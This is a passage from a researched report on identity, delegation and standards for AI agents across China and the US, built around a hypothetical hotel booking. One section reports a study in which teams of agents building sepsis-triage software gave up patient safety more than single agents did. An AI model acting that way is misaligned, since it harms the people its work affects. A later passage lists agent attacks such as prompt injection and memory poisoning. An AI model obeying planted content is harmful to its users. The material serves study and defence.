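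Google had a sound technical reason in the CNNIC case, and Langley compared the failure to one by a French government agency in 2013. But a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that an American company can make a Chinese authority's certificates useless for much of the world with a browser update.

CNNIC now issues certificates for AI agents.

### Registering the hotel's agent with Alibaba Cloud

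Alibaba Cloud and CNNIC jointly developed the Agent Trust Service, which registers agents and gives them certificates. Alibaba Cloud's *My agents* and Alibaba Cloud's *Register your first agent* set out the procedure. For the hotel it would go like this:

1. The hotel's company submits its name, a document number and a picture of the document. A person reviews them.
2. The company enters the agent's domain, a version number, a description of up to 150 characters, and the address where the agent accepts MCP, A2A or other requests. The service generates a name such as ati://v1.0.0.booking.example.com.
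3. The service generates a piece of text, and the company publishes it in the domain's DNS records. DNS is the internet's directory of domains, and only someone who controls a domain can change its records.
4. The company creates a key pair on its own computer and sends only the public key.
5. CNNIC does a final domain check, reviews the registrant and issues an identity certificate.
6. The company publishes further DNS records so that other agents can find and check this one. Once CNNIC has entered the registration in a log, the agent becomes active.

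The agent also needs an ordinary web certificate for its server. Alibaba Cloud's *What is ATS* describes three levels of checking. At the basic level, the two agents exchange certificates and confirm that the identity certificates lead back to CNNIC's private root. The enhanced level adds a fresh proof that the registration is in the log. The log uses a Merkle tree, which combines digital fingerprints in pairs until one remains, so a proof for one entry among a million needs only about 20 fingerprints. At the advanced level, the agent's key must also match a fingerprint in protected DNS records, so an attacker who had tricked the certificate authority would also have to tamper with DNS.

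All this gives the assistant good evidence of which agent it has reached and which company registered it. The evidence of what the agent can do is much weaker, because the company writes the description itself. Registration also does not give the agent permission to charge anyone.

An American assistant could accept the certificate only if its developer added CNNIC's private root for agents, which browsers do not include. No browser maker needs to approve that choice, so the decisions of 2015 are no formal obstacle. CNNIC has also adopted the kind of remedy Langley recommended at the time, a public log in which a wrongly issued certificate would show up. An American developer would probably want somebody independent of Alibaba and CNNIC to keep a copy of the log. If the hotel's agent insists on the basic check, the American assistant also needs a certificate from CNNIC, unless the hotel accepts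 an American root.

### Decentralised identifiers and signed credentials

The decentralised identifiers (DIDs) that ANP uses remove the need for a common root, at least at the start. One in Chang's slides begins did:wba:awiki.ai:cgw, which names the method (wba), a domain (awiki.ai) and an account (cgw). Another agent uses the domain to find a document with the account's public key. No certificate authority takes part, but the identifiers are not fully decentralised, because a registrar that suspends the domain also takes the identity offline.

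A DID lets the assistant confirm that it is dealing with the same agent as last week, but not that the agent belongs to a hotel. To prove that, the hotel presents a signed credential in which an issuer, such as a local business register, states that the holder of this DID runs a licensed hotel. The assistant checks the issuer's signature and the credential's dates, and has the hotel's agent prove that it controls the DID.

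The two countries then have to agree on which issuers to trust and for which claims. This may be politically easier than accepting each other's root authorities, since an American company could rely on a Chinese register to confirm who owns a hotel without relying on it to confirm that the hotel's software is secure. The countries also need compatible definitions, because "licensed" may cover different checks in Zhejiang and Illinois. The W3C group plans to write a credential format, trust levels and rules for withdrawal, but until it does, the parties would have to settle these privately.

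### Authority for 1,800 yuan

Applications usually receive limited permission through an access token under OAuth, the standard behind buttons that let one website use an account on another. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a token as an expression of the owner's consent, with a scope and a duration. The owner approves a request, an authorisation server issues the token, and the application uses it without learning the owner's password. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) explains that extensions can restrict a token to one recipient and add structured details such as an amount.

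Suppose the traveller has chosen the room at 890 yuan a night, or 1,780 yuan for both nights. At 14:00 Hangzhou time the traveller approves a payment of up to 1,800 yuan in total, valid for 30 minutes, and their bank signs the grant. The assistant passes authority to the hotel's agent, and that agent passes a narrower part of it to a payment agent run by a Chinese payment company, which pays the hotel and collects the money from the bank afterwards.

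| Signed by | Given to | Limit | Purpose | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller's bank | The assistant | 1,800 yuan | One hotel booking in Hangzhou | 14:30 |
| The assistant | The hotel's agent | 1,780 yuan | Two nights at this hotel | 14:30 |
| The hotel's agent | The payment agent | 1,780 yuan | One payment to the hotel's account | 14:20 |

No grant may allow a higher amount, a later end date or a wider purpose than the one above it. *AGENTCAP (2026)* describes how to verify this chain of grants. The payment agent starts with its own grant and works up to the bank's, checking each one's signature and limits and whether anyone has withdrawn it.

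The other parties have their own checks. The assistant confirms the hotel agent's identity and the total price before it passes anything on. The hotel's agent must recognise the bank and check the grants from the assistant and the bank before it holds the room. Before the bank pays out, it checks the whole chain and confirms that nobody has already used the grant. If the hotel tried to add the 10 per cent service charge from the earlier example, the total would be 1,958 yuan and the payment agent would refuse.

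At 14:12 the traveller cancels. The assistant sends the hotel's agent a cancellation for the task and tells the bank to withdraw its grant. Withdrawing that grant invalidates the two below it. If the payment agent checks at 14:13, it finds the withdrawal and stops. If it paid at 14:11, the withdrawal cannot bring the money back, and the traveller has to claim a refund under the hotel's free-cancellation terms. The traveller could also cancel in the few seconds between the payment agent's check and its payment. The bank can close that gap by reserving the money when the agent checks, much as hotels already place a hold on a card.

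OAuth alone does not produce this chain. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that its token-exchange extension can record who acts for whom, but does not make the authority shrink at each step. The extension has a field for recording the original chain, which developers may leave out, so *AIP* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that the exchanged token keeps no such record. *AIP* is more convincing when it says that each domain of trust needs its own authorisation server, and that one server cannot use another's tokens without a prior arrangement.

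A different kind of token, the macaroon, lets its holder add limits without contacting the issuer. The bank uses a secret key K and a one-way function H to compute s₁ = H(K, "at most 1,800 yuan"). The assistant computes s₂ = H(s₁, "this hotel only") and passes on s₂ without s₁. The hotel's agent can add more limits but cannot reverse H to remove one. However, checking a macaroon requires K, and anyone with K can also forge grants. An American bank is unlikely to give K to a hotel in Hangzhou, so the hotel would have to ask the bank to check every booking. Chains of public-key signatures avoid this, though the companies still need to agree on how to express the limits and whose signature may start a chain.

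### Long chains, late cancellations and stolen keys

The chain gets weaker with each agent added. An agent often summarises a job when passing it on, and the next agent may then use a credential that identifies the program but not the user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem. If the payment agent passed a job to a currency-exchange agent in this way, the exchange agent's request could be genuine but have no visible connection to the traveller or the 1,800 yuan limit.

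Narrowing each grant is not enough either, because the hotel's agent could give two payment agents 1,780 yuan each. Each grant is within the limit of the one above, but together they allow 3,560 yuan. Somebody has to keep a running total, and here only the bank can. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) covers systems that track such shared limits. It also covers a system for withdrawing a single link in a chain of permission, in which an agent keeps its access as long as another independent chain remains valid. The hotel's payment agent needs something like this because it serves other guests and should keep working when one of them cancels.

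Distance makes withdrawal slower. To learn about the 14:12 cancellation, the payment agent has to reach the bank's server in America over a cross-border connection that can be slow or fail. If no answer comes, it can refuse the payment and annoy a guest who hasn't cancelled, or go ahead and risk paying on a cancelled grant. *AGENTCAP* rules out relying on an earlier "valid" result. That is safe, but it makes long chains fail more often. If each of five lookups works 99 per cent of the time, all five work only about 95 per cent of the time. Short-lived grants limit the damage when a lookup fails. The payment agent's grant ends at 14:20, so a missed cancellation leaves eight minutes of risk instead of the 18 left on the traveller's original grant.

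A thief with the hotel's private key can produce signatures identical to the hotel's own. Many companies make such a theft worse by letting several agents use the same key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared keys. With a shared key, the owner may be unable to tell which agent the thief is imitating, and cancelling the key stops all of them. Alibaba Cloud's service gives each agent its own certificate, but cancelling it is permanent, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Certificate management*, so the hotel would have to register the agent again.

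One defence is to keep long-term credentials, such as passwords, away from the agent. Alibaba Cloud's separate Agent ID Guard product gives agents temporary credentials with a limited scope while they run. *从Agent到机器人，乌镇探讨AI治理中国方案* (徐, 2026), a report from Wuzhen, describes a similar approach at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. Ant's agents run in an isolated environment without the user's account credentials. When an agent tries to buy something, a gateway compares the request with the task, time and amount that the user approved. A malicious tool that takes over the agent therefore has no password to steal, but it can still misuse any permission the user has given.

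### The cost of being traceable

A hotel's agent does business with the public, so a public identity carries little risk. But if a personal assistant shows the same identifier to hotels, pharmacies and newspapers, they can combine their records and learn a great deal about its user. A log that nobody can alter makes this worse, because mistaken or revealing entries stay there. Alibaba Cloud says regulators can use its log to check agents' registration and communication.

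An assistant could use a different DID for each business and show only the credential the business needs, such as proof that a bank has guaranteed the payment. The issuer would know which person is behind each identifier and could disclose their name in a case of fraud. This is a sensible compromise within one country, but two countries would have to agree on whose courts and police can make the issuer disclose a name. An American company might refuse a request that a Chinese company would have to obey. Hotels in China must register their guests' passports, so the traveller would gain little privacy for this booking, but would gain some for searches that don't lead to a booking.

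### Genuine agents that behave badly

Developers can change a model without changing the certificate, and the same model can respond differently to the same request. Otsuka and colleagues write that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee how it will behave. Groups of agents have a further problem, even if every member is genuine and well-meaning.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents that ran on the same model. In one task they had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The researchers had made it impossible to do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, and it cost $4,000 to treat a patient and $500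 to discharge one. Catching 95 per cent of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

Either one agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the teams' software caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, a news recommender that had to choose between readership and avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

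The main explanation in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Another Claude model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete system, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points when the researchers controlled for the three behaviours. This is a statistical association, and the model that read the transcripts knew how each run had ended. In the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

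The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it. This combination also worked best for teams of Opus 4.1 agents writing consulting proposals, a task on which that model was one of those with a clear gap. Having agents review one another's work or use a group chat did not reliably help.

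All the models came from one developer, and all the agents in a team worked towards one goal under one manager, so agents from different companies may do better or worse. The remedy would be much harder to apply to the hotel booking, because nobody can appoint a safety lead with power over the assistant in Chicago, the hotel's agent and the payment agent.

### Who pays when agents call other agents

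At Wuzhen, Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, argued that agents are hard to supervise and that it is hard to say who is liable for what they do, according to Science and Technology Daily. An ordinary app has fairly fixed functions, while an agent learns, changes and may call on other agents. According to a second report in the newspaper, Wu recommended checks before an agent acts, an audit of its behaviour while it works, and tracing and evidence-gathering afterwards, as well as security tests and a system to monitor threats from agents. A Siemens vice-president for cybersecurity said that riskier tasks need closer human supervision. These measures would help to establish what happened, but they don't settle who is liable.

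A company representative at the summit's law forum proposed that responsibility should follow the chain of authorisation, link by link. China National Radio (央广网) reported the proposal without naming the company. Under this rule, the payment company would be liable if its agent charged more than its grant allowed, and the assistant's company would be liable if the assistant booked March when the traveller asked for April. The signed grants would be good evidence in both cases. Cui Li of the telecoms company ZTE proposed dividing responsibility by function instead, with device makers responsible for users' information, model providers for the model's behaviour and network operators for the connection.

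Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. In September China's Supreme People's Court issued its first guidance on AI disputes, which China National Radio says covers personality rights, self-driving vehicles and copyright. Wen Jia, Alibaba's head of public affairs, argued in Wuzhen that Chinese people came to trust mobile payments because they trusted the government to regulate them, but an American traveller using a payment agent in Hangzhou has no history of relying on that government's regulation.

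Link-by-link responsibility works best when one party has clearly exceeded its authority. It helps much less when the assistant misreads the hotel's cancellation deadline because the message gave no time zone. Both agents had valid certificates and stayed within their grants, but the traveller still has to pay for the unused room.

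## The United Nations standards group that Comparin co-chairs

The ITU was founded in 1865 to deal with telegraphy. It now has 194 member states and more than 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations (ITU, 2026). It coordinates the world's use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits and publishes technical standards called Recommendations.

Study groups write the Recommendations, and Study Group 17 handles security. According to the ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026), 410 people from 54 countries took part in its meeting in Geneva from 1 to 10 June 2026. They added 71 items to the group's work programme, on subjects from AI agents to the biometric authentication of livestock.

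A study group can set up a focus group to do preparatory work. Comparin co-chairs the Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI (FG-TIDA). Anyone from an ITU member country can join it for free, according to the ITU's instructions for participants, whereas Study Group 17's own meetings admit only members and invited experts. FG-TIDA approves its reports by consensus and must hand all of them to Study Group 17 when its term ends. The study group can then turn a report into a draft Recommendation, rewrite it or put it aside.

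A draft goes through one of two approval procedures. In the faster one, the study group agrees on a text and members get a last call for comments. In the traditional one, the ITU consults governments before the final decision. In June the study group approved ten Recommendations by the traditional procedure and did not approve an eleventh, on how to implement digital watermarks. Under the rules of the ITU (2024), its standards assembly can also approve, modify or reject drafts.

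Recommendations are voluntary. The ITU does not enforce its standards, as The Next Web (2026) points out, so their influence depends on whether companies and governments adopt them. A government can make a Recommendation binding in its own country by writing it into law. Some have spread widely without being made law. For example, browser makers adopted internet engineers' adaptation of X.509, Study Group 17's certificate format.

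But a common format does not determine whose certificates to trust, as Google's break with CNNIC showed. FG-TIDA is supposed to work on that problem.

### The group's task and its leaders

The ITU launched FG-TIDA on 9 July 2026 at its AI for Good summit in Geneva, with Comparin and Amir Banifatemi as co-chairs. In the announcement, Comparin said that agents "will soon negotiate, transact and make decisions on our behalf". She said the world needs common foundations before then to establish who the agents are, when to trust them and how people stay in control. Banifatemi said that identity shows who is acting and trustworthiness shows how that actor can be expected to behave.

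The ITU's terms of reference for the group include a common set of terms among the planned results. Shared terms are useful because two companies may both promise to identify "the agent" when one means the model and the other means the running program. The group also plans reference architectures, which are general designs showing the parts a system needs and how they connect. Its trust frameworks would describe how one party comes to trust an agent, keeps checking it and withdraws trust if it misbehaves. Other planned work covers security criteria, benchmarks and a way to write trust rules that software can read. A standards roadmap would identify gaps and suggest which organisation should fill each one.

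An annex suggests more specific studies. Members could work out what a grant of authority from a person to an agent must contain, or whether X.509 can be adapted for agents. They could also examine agent payments, including the schemes that Mastercard and Visa are developing. The annex also suggests many studies on identity for people, with cases such as refugees who need documents and graduates who want a foreign employer to accept a diploma.

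Comparin was already working on agent identity at the ITU before the group existed. The programme for an ITU workshop in March 2026 lists her as a standardisation expert at Thales Digital Identity & Security, part of the French technology company Thales, and as chair of the Study Group 17 working party on digital identity and certificates. She also edits two of the study group's drafts: *Terminology and design guidelines for Agentic AI identity management* (2025), with Keundug Park as co-editor, and *Globally interoperable digital identity (including humans/enterprise/non-humans i.e. Agentic AI)* (2025), a technical report on why identity systems fail to work across borders.

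Thales supports both drafts. It sells identity technology and would gain if every agent needed a verified identity, so Comparin has a professional interest in the cooperation she called for. This is normal in standards work, where most experts have an employer who pays for their time.

The leadership changed slightly between June and July. The summary of the June meeting names Comparin as chair and Liangliang Zhang of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, as vice-chair. The July announcement names the two co-chairs but not Zhang, and says a larger team would follow.

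### Protocols are out of scope

Comparin reportedly proposed joint work on protocols and safeguards, but her group's terms of reference exclude "Agentic AI protocols" and "AI governance". FG-TIDA can do some of the work on safeguards but has no mandate to write a successor to A2A or to choose between A2A and ANP.

She may have been talking about what companies should do, not about FG-TIDA's programme. Still, a reader of the interview could easily conclude that a UN group was about to bring Chinese and American engineers together on a protocol, which FG-TIDA can't do. The hotel booking in Hangzhou roughly illustrates what the group can and can't do.

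| Part of the booking | FG-TIDA's mandate |
|---|---|
| The layout of the request and the reply | Outside: agent protocols |
| How the assistant finds the hotel's agent | Inside: agent discovery |
| Who runs the hotel's agent | Inside: identity |
| Whether the assistant may spend 1,800 yuan | Inside: a suggested study of delegation |
| Whether an agent has started to behave oddly | Inside: a suggested study of behaviour |
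| Which country's regulator may inspect the agent | Probably outside: AI governance |

The exclusion is not very clear-cut. Agent cards are part of the A2A protocol, so it would be hard to design discovery without considering the protocol. One of the studies in the annex would also specify the "components and protocols" needed to enforce decisions about trust while agents are running. The exclusion presumably covers the messages agents use to hand each other work, but not those they use to check each other.

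Other parts of the ITU do deal with protocols. In March, Study Group 11 announced a technical report on signalling and protocols for networks in which agents collaborate, in the ITU's *LS/o on the initiation of new Technical Report QSTR.ACC* (2026). Chinese organisations, including China Mobile and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, submitted the ITU's *Proposal to initiate a new work item* (2026) to Study Group 13. It concerns communication between agents in 5G and later mobile networks. Judging by their titles, both documents cover what a phone company's network must do for agents rather than how a travel assistant books a room.

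### Trust across borders

FG-TIDA would probably help Chinese-American cooperation most by developing a way for each country to rely on the other's records without adopting its system. The terms of reference call for an architecture that does this "while respecting sovereign implementations", and they suggest studying existing systems, such as the one the International Civil Aviation Organization maintains for passports.

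Each country signs the data on the chips in its passports. A border officer in another country checks the signature with the issuing country's public key. This lets a Chinese officer confirm that the United States issued a passport, without accepting American rules on who gets one.

A signed credential for the hotel's licence could work the same way. The assistant in Chicago would look up the Chinese business register's public key and a machine-readable description of what the register checks before it issues a licence. If the register only checks documents, that may be enough for a booking of 1,780 yuan, but a travel company about to pay for a thousand rooms in advance might want proof that somebody had visited the building.

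Passports are the easier case because a country has one passport authority, or a few, and governments have spent decades agreeing on the format. Agents could carry credentials from thousands of registers, banks and companies. Somebody would have to govern the common list, deciding which issuers belong on it and removing those that become careless. Comparin's draft report on identity across borders describes an urgent need for a governance model. Her focus group is allowed to study the governance conditions for trust to work between countries, but not AI governance itself, and its members will have to work out the boundary between the two.

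### Twenty-five items on agents

Study Group 17 has a much larger programme than its focus group. The ITU's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), sent to the Internet Engineering Task Force on 26 June, lists 25 work items on agents. Eight were under way before the June meeting, and the study group added the other 17 there. It approved no text on agents. The closest it came was a general draft on security requirements for AI systems, which passed the first stage of the traditional approval procedure.

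One of the new items, the ITU's *Security framework and requirements for invocation by AI agent*, covers calls from an AI agent to another agent or a tool. In the Hangzhou booking, the hotel's agent makes such a call when it asks the payment agent to collect the money. An attacker could intercept the message, impersonate the payment agent or interfere with a later step in the job. The drafters argue that existing standards cover only single agents or isolated steps, while permissions change during a job. They plan to set security requirements for all the parties and a standard sequence for the calls.

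Another new item is a technical report on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents. It lists ten kinds of threat, starting with prompt injection. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false note in the agent's memory, and the agent later relies on it. In cross-session leakage, information from one session appears in another. The ITU's *Proposal for the update of XSTR.stv-OC* (2026) shows that ETRI, a Korean research institute, submitted text for the report in May. A report on a single product can become outdated quickly, but it gives the drafters of general rules actual faults to consider. FG-TIDA's annex proposes a similar study of open-source agents, so the two groups could duplicate each other's work.

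A third item, which is more doubtful, would let agents exchange signed trust scores with a margin of uncertainty. The hotel's agent might learn, for example, that some assessor gives the assistant 0.8, plus or minus 0.1. The signature would prove who gave the score, but not that the score is right. Srinivasan and colleagues' results suggest that a score an agent earned working alone could be badly wrong once the agent joins a team.

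The study group registered Comparin's draft on terms and design guidelines in December 2025 and plans to finish it in December 2027. The security framework for calls between agents is targeted for early 2028. By comparison, A2A went from publication to a frozen version 1.0 in eleven months. The Next Web expects companies to have set their own de facto standards before FG-TIDA recommends anything. The ITU would then have to either describe what companies already do or ask them to change it.

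### Chinese and American backers

Chinese organisations support many of the drafts. China Mobile, Ant Group and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology back the framework for calls between agents. China Mobile, the equipment maker ZTE, the phone maker vivo and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology support the ITU's *Security requirements and guidelines for Artificial Intelligence agent*. China Telecom, China Mobile and ZTE submitted the ITU's *Proposed new work item on X.aaia-sec* (2026), on the security of autonomous agents. Ant Group, the academy and China Telecom made an earlier proposal, the ITU's *Proposed new work item on X.sr-taimas* (2025), on teams of agents that run on users' devices.

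American backing is much harder to find. The closest to a joint Chinese-American item is the ITU's *A multi-party, agentic, and eXtensible trust framework*, on agents that manage telecoms networks. Its supporters are Huawei and Broadcom Europe, a subsidiary of the American chip and software company Broadcom. But Arnaud Taddei, who chairs Study Group 17, works for Broadcom Europe, so the company's support may reflect his commitment to the ITU more than any American plan to work with Huawei. The ITU's *Canonical agentic AI identity data model* (2026) has Canada as its supporter, but it lists the American standards agency NIST and the Linux Foundation's A2A project among the bodies to keep in contact with.

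The imbalance was even greater across all security subjects in June. Of 221 written contributions, the ITU credits 78.3 to South Korea, 72.6 to China and one to the United States, with the fractions presumably coming from joint papers. South Korea and China together account for about 68 per cent. The count probably misses some American work, because a company such as Broadcom can contribute through a European subsidiary.

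American companies use the ITU when it serves their interests. An ITU list of new members includes Amazon and the security company Zscaler. In August, according to the ITU's register of contributions, Amazon and Cisco joined the United Kingdom in proposing changes to a draft on a common format for security records, though that draft is not about agents.

The March workshop came closer to what Comparin described. Ken Huang, who co-chairs AI safety groups at the Cloud Security Alliance, and Jiaming Ye of China Mobile were on the programme for the same session on the second day. Both were working on how agents find one another. Huang's subject was a universal directory of agents, and Ye's was what a network of agents needs from the internet's domain name system. Comparin and an engineer from the American health company CVS also spoke in that session. A Cisco engineer was on the programme for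 the next session, on how people delegate authority to agents. The speakers from Google and Apple had a different subject, digital wallets for people.

### The meetings in Chongqing and Paris

Study Group 17 scheduled a week of working meetings in Chongqing, in south-western China, for 7 to 11 September. It planned mainly to advance drafts before its next full meeting in January, and to hold half-day workshops on AI security and on transport. China Mobile filed a revised text of the framework for calls between agents on 25 August. The filing shows that the drafters were preparing for Chongqing, but it does not show that anyone agreed to the text there. The study group's identity experts also planned to discuss trust and agents in New York on 17 September.

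When Comparin spoke in Wuzhen, FG-TIDA had a mandate and two co-chairs but had not yet met. Its first meeting was due in Paris on 30 November and 1 December, four weeks after Comparin's interview. Secure Identity Alliance's *SAVE THE DATE! Paris Week 2026* (2026), a notice from an industry association that supports the group, lists UNESCO as the venue and the French Ministry of the Interior as the host. The notice dates from 1 November, so it confirms only that the meeting was planned. The second meeting is due in Geneva on 19 January 2027, the day before the study group's full meeting opens.

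According to the same notice, FG-TIDA has "a very strong and broad consensus" behind it, with 42 member states, 400 participants and 54 countries. These numbers are almost identical to the attendance at Study Group 17's whole June meeting in Geneva, where the study group approved FG-TIDA. They include people who had come to discuss other topics, such as livestock.

### A seat for every government

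Every member state has a seat at the ITU, which supporters consider its main advantage. Governments issue passports and business licences, so a system for checking such documents across borders needs governments to take part. Smaller countries also get a say. Uganda, Senegal and Mali all contributed papers in June, and few of their companies can afford to send engineers to every industry group that might affect them.

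Critics prefer engineering bodies led by industry because they fear that governments will use technical standards to gain control. This worry is reasonable for agents, since a rule that lets customers trace them would also help the police do so. Having France's interior ministry host the first meeting will not reassure these critics, although the ministry is also responsible for identity documents.

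A government could still impose such a rule at home if the subject were kept away from the ITU. But an ITU standard could help the rule spread to other countries, where a ministry may find it easier to copy an international standard into law than to defend a rule of its own.

Industry analyst Patrick Donegan raised a different objection in TelecomTV's *What's the point of the ITU in cybersecurity?*, asking Taddei to make sense of collaboration between states that break into one another's critical infrastructure. A standard can still be useful when states distrust each other, because engineers on both sides can inspect a published signature format for weaknesses. But distrust makes it harder to agree on who should keep the list of trusted issuers.

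Secrecy is a more practical complaint. In its June letter, Study Group 17 asked the Internet Engineering Task Force to map where the two groups' work overlaps and to help agree on a common identity system for agents and humans, starting with the draft that Comparin co-edits. The task force replied on 1 September. The register entry, the ITU's *LS/i/r on Agentic AI, prior and after the SG17 5th plenary* (2026), is public, but only people with a member's account can open the reply, so outsiders can't learn from the register whether the task force agreed to help. By contrast, anyone can read the A2A specification.

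The choice between governments and industry is less stark in practice, because specifications move between the two. The Secure Identity Alliance developed a set of interfaces for national identity systems that is now an ITU Recommendation. The OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, discussed identity and delegation for agents at an ITU workshop, according to its *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI*. The ITU's *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026) records that on 30 July Study Group 17 approved inviting the foundation to join FG-TIDA. Chinese and American engineers could do the technical work elsewhere and bring the result to the ITU for governments to approve.

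There was only one American contribution in June, which may not reflect government policy. The government may distrust the ITU, but it is also possible that American companies are content to write their standards elsewhere, or that the delegation had little to say that month. If American organisations stay away, the texts on agents that Study Group 17 sends to governments for approval will be mostly Asian and European work.

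## China's agent standards and the proposals made at Wuzhen

Study Group 17 plans to finish its main drafts on agents in late 2027 and early 2028. China published national standards on much the same subjects in June 2026, and by late July Chinese bodies had issued the first identity codes under them.

The policy behind the standards, usually called the Implementation Opinions in English, dates from 8 May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), three agencies issued it jointly: the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). In China, an "opinions" document sets priorities for officials and industry but is not law.

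### The Opinions of May 2026

In Sinocism's translation, an agent is an intelligent system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act on its own. The definition does not mention language models or goals, so it is broad enough to cover robots and perhaps smart thermostats.

The agencies want a complete system of standards, covering products, data exchange, quality, security and "trustworthy certification". They want basic standards soon for the interfaces between agents and the software, services and hardware they use. They also want to promote the Agent Interconnection Protocol, a Chinese project, and they support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, the media and public security. They ask for research on how agents recognise one another, and for tools that detect and block an agent's non-compliant behaviour. They tell Chinese organisations to take an active part in writing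 international standards, as many already do at the ITU.

A University of Hong Kong note, *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026), calls this a typical top-down approach, with 19 priority scenarios from farming to the courts, and contrasts it with the bottom-up framework Singapore published in January. On interconnection, though, the agencies were backing work already in progress. In July 2025, the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which works under MIIT, had started a joint initiative on agent protocols with more than 80 companies and institutions. Huawei, Tsinghua University, China Telecom and others were running pilots by December, according to 马's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*.

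### The seven parts of GB/Z 185-2026

The State Administration for Market Regulation announced the result, GB/Z 185-2026, on 26 June. Securities Times' *智能体互联“国标”发布* (2026) reports that over a hundred experts from more than 70 companies, universities and institutes took part, that they received over 600 public comments, and that they built a prototype to check the core functions. (马 counts eight standards but lists the same seven subjects as everybody else.)

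MIIT's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains what each part specifies. The last column lists the closest equivalent in the two protocols that originated in the United States.

| Part | What it specifies | Closest equivalent in MCP or A2A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The overall architecture | Each protocol has its own |
| 2 | Identity codes: how to build, assign and manage them | None; A2A relies on the agent's web domain |
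| 3 | Registration, accounts, credentials and authentication | Access tokens and signed agent cards, without a common registrar |
| 4 | Descriptions of what an agent can do, and how to publish and update them | A2A's agent card |
| 5 | How one agent discovers another | A2A's fixed path for cards |
| 6 | Interaction between two agents, in groups, or in a mix of both | A2A's messages and tasks |
| 7 | The process and data formats for using external tools | MCP |

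The hotel's company would apply to a registration service provider to get an identity code for its booking agent. The provider verifies the agent, opens an account, assigns the agent a unique code and issues credentials that the agent can later use to prove the code is its own.

The codes are hierarchical, like phone numbers. Someone calling Hangzhou from Chicago dials 86 for China and then 571 for the city, so the Chicago exchange can route the call without a list of every phone in Hangzhou. An agent code could work the same way, with the first part showing which register to check and the rest identifying the agent, but MIIT's explanation doesn't give a field-by-field layout.

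The provider can also update, suspend, reactivate or revoke a registration. A hotel that suspects somebody has stolen its key could suspend the agent's registration overnight and reactivate it in the morning, whereas cancelling one of Alibaba Cloud's certificates is permanent.

The architecture divides a transaction among five domains, and the Hangzhou booking would involve all of them. The traveller is in the User Domain and the two agents are in the Agent Domain. The Management Service Domain holds identities and credentials. The Interconnection Service Domain stores the agents' descriptions, handles searches for them and routes messages. The hotel's reservation system is in the Resource Access Domain.

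The hotel publishes a description of its agent in the interconnection service, where the assistant searches for an agent that books rooms in Hangzhou. The two agents authenticate each other, and the hotel checks what the assistant is allowed to do. The assistant then sends its request, and the hotel's agent calls the reservation system as a tool. The Chinese design's searchable service fills a gap in A2A, which has no standard registry.

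### Voluntary for now

The series does not mandate identity codes, although some reports say it does. It is technical guidance, which is marked GB/Z, while mandatory Chinese national standards are marked GB and recommended ones GB/T. Zhu Meina, a deputy director of the market regulator's standards department, said at the press conference that the regulator chose guidance to accommodate several technical approaches and leave room for trial and error.

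Companies may choose whether to follow the standard. MIIT wrote in its explanation that agents "shall complete mutual identity authentication before any interaction", but this requirement applies only to those that follow the standard.

That may change, as Zhu also said that the regulator would, at a suitable time, turn the identity-code standards into mandatory national ones. She gave no date and did not say which agents the requirement would cover. A rule for agents that move money would be much narrower than one for all phone assistants. The regulator is also speeding up work on standards for auditing agents and for transactions between them.

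The state broadcaster reported in July that the organisers of a promotion event in Beijing had issued over 2,000 codes to agents in important industries. The report, *给“AI”发身份证！* (2026), adds that an English translation of the series was already public, that Russian and Arabic versions would follow, and that promotion abroad would start with regions such as South-East Asia. The number of codes is not comparable with the 310 valid agent cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found on the open web, because a code shows only that somebody has registered an agent, while a card invites strangers to send it work. More than 50 companies were running pilots at the end of June, which is probably a better guide to actual use.

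### What a translator could and couldn't do

MIIT acknowledges MCP and A2A but says that no consensus has formed around them and that they don't fully meet the industry's needs. Liu, Yu and colleagues at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications made a similar complaint a year earlier in *ACPs* (2025), calling MCP, A2A and ANP fragmented and tied to particular scenarios. They proposed a suite with separate protocols for registration, discovery, interaction and tools, and demonstrated it on a restaurant booking. GB/Z 185-2026 divides these functions in a very similar way. A new suite adds to the fragmentation until people adopt it.

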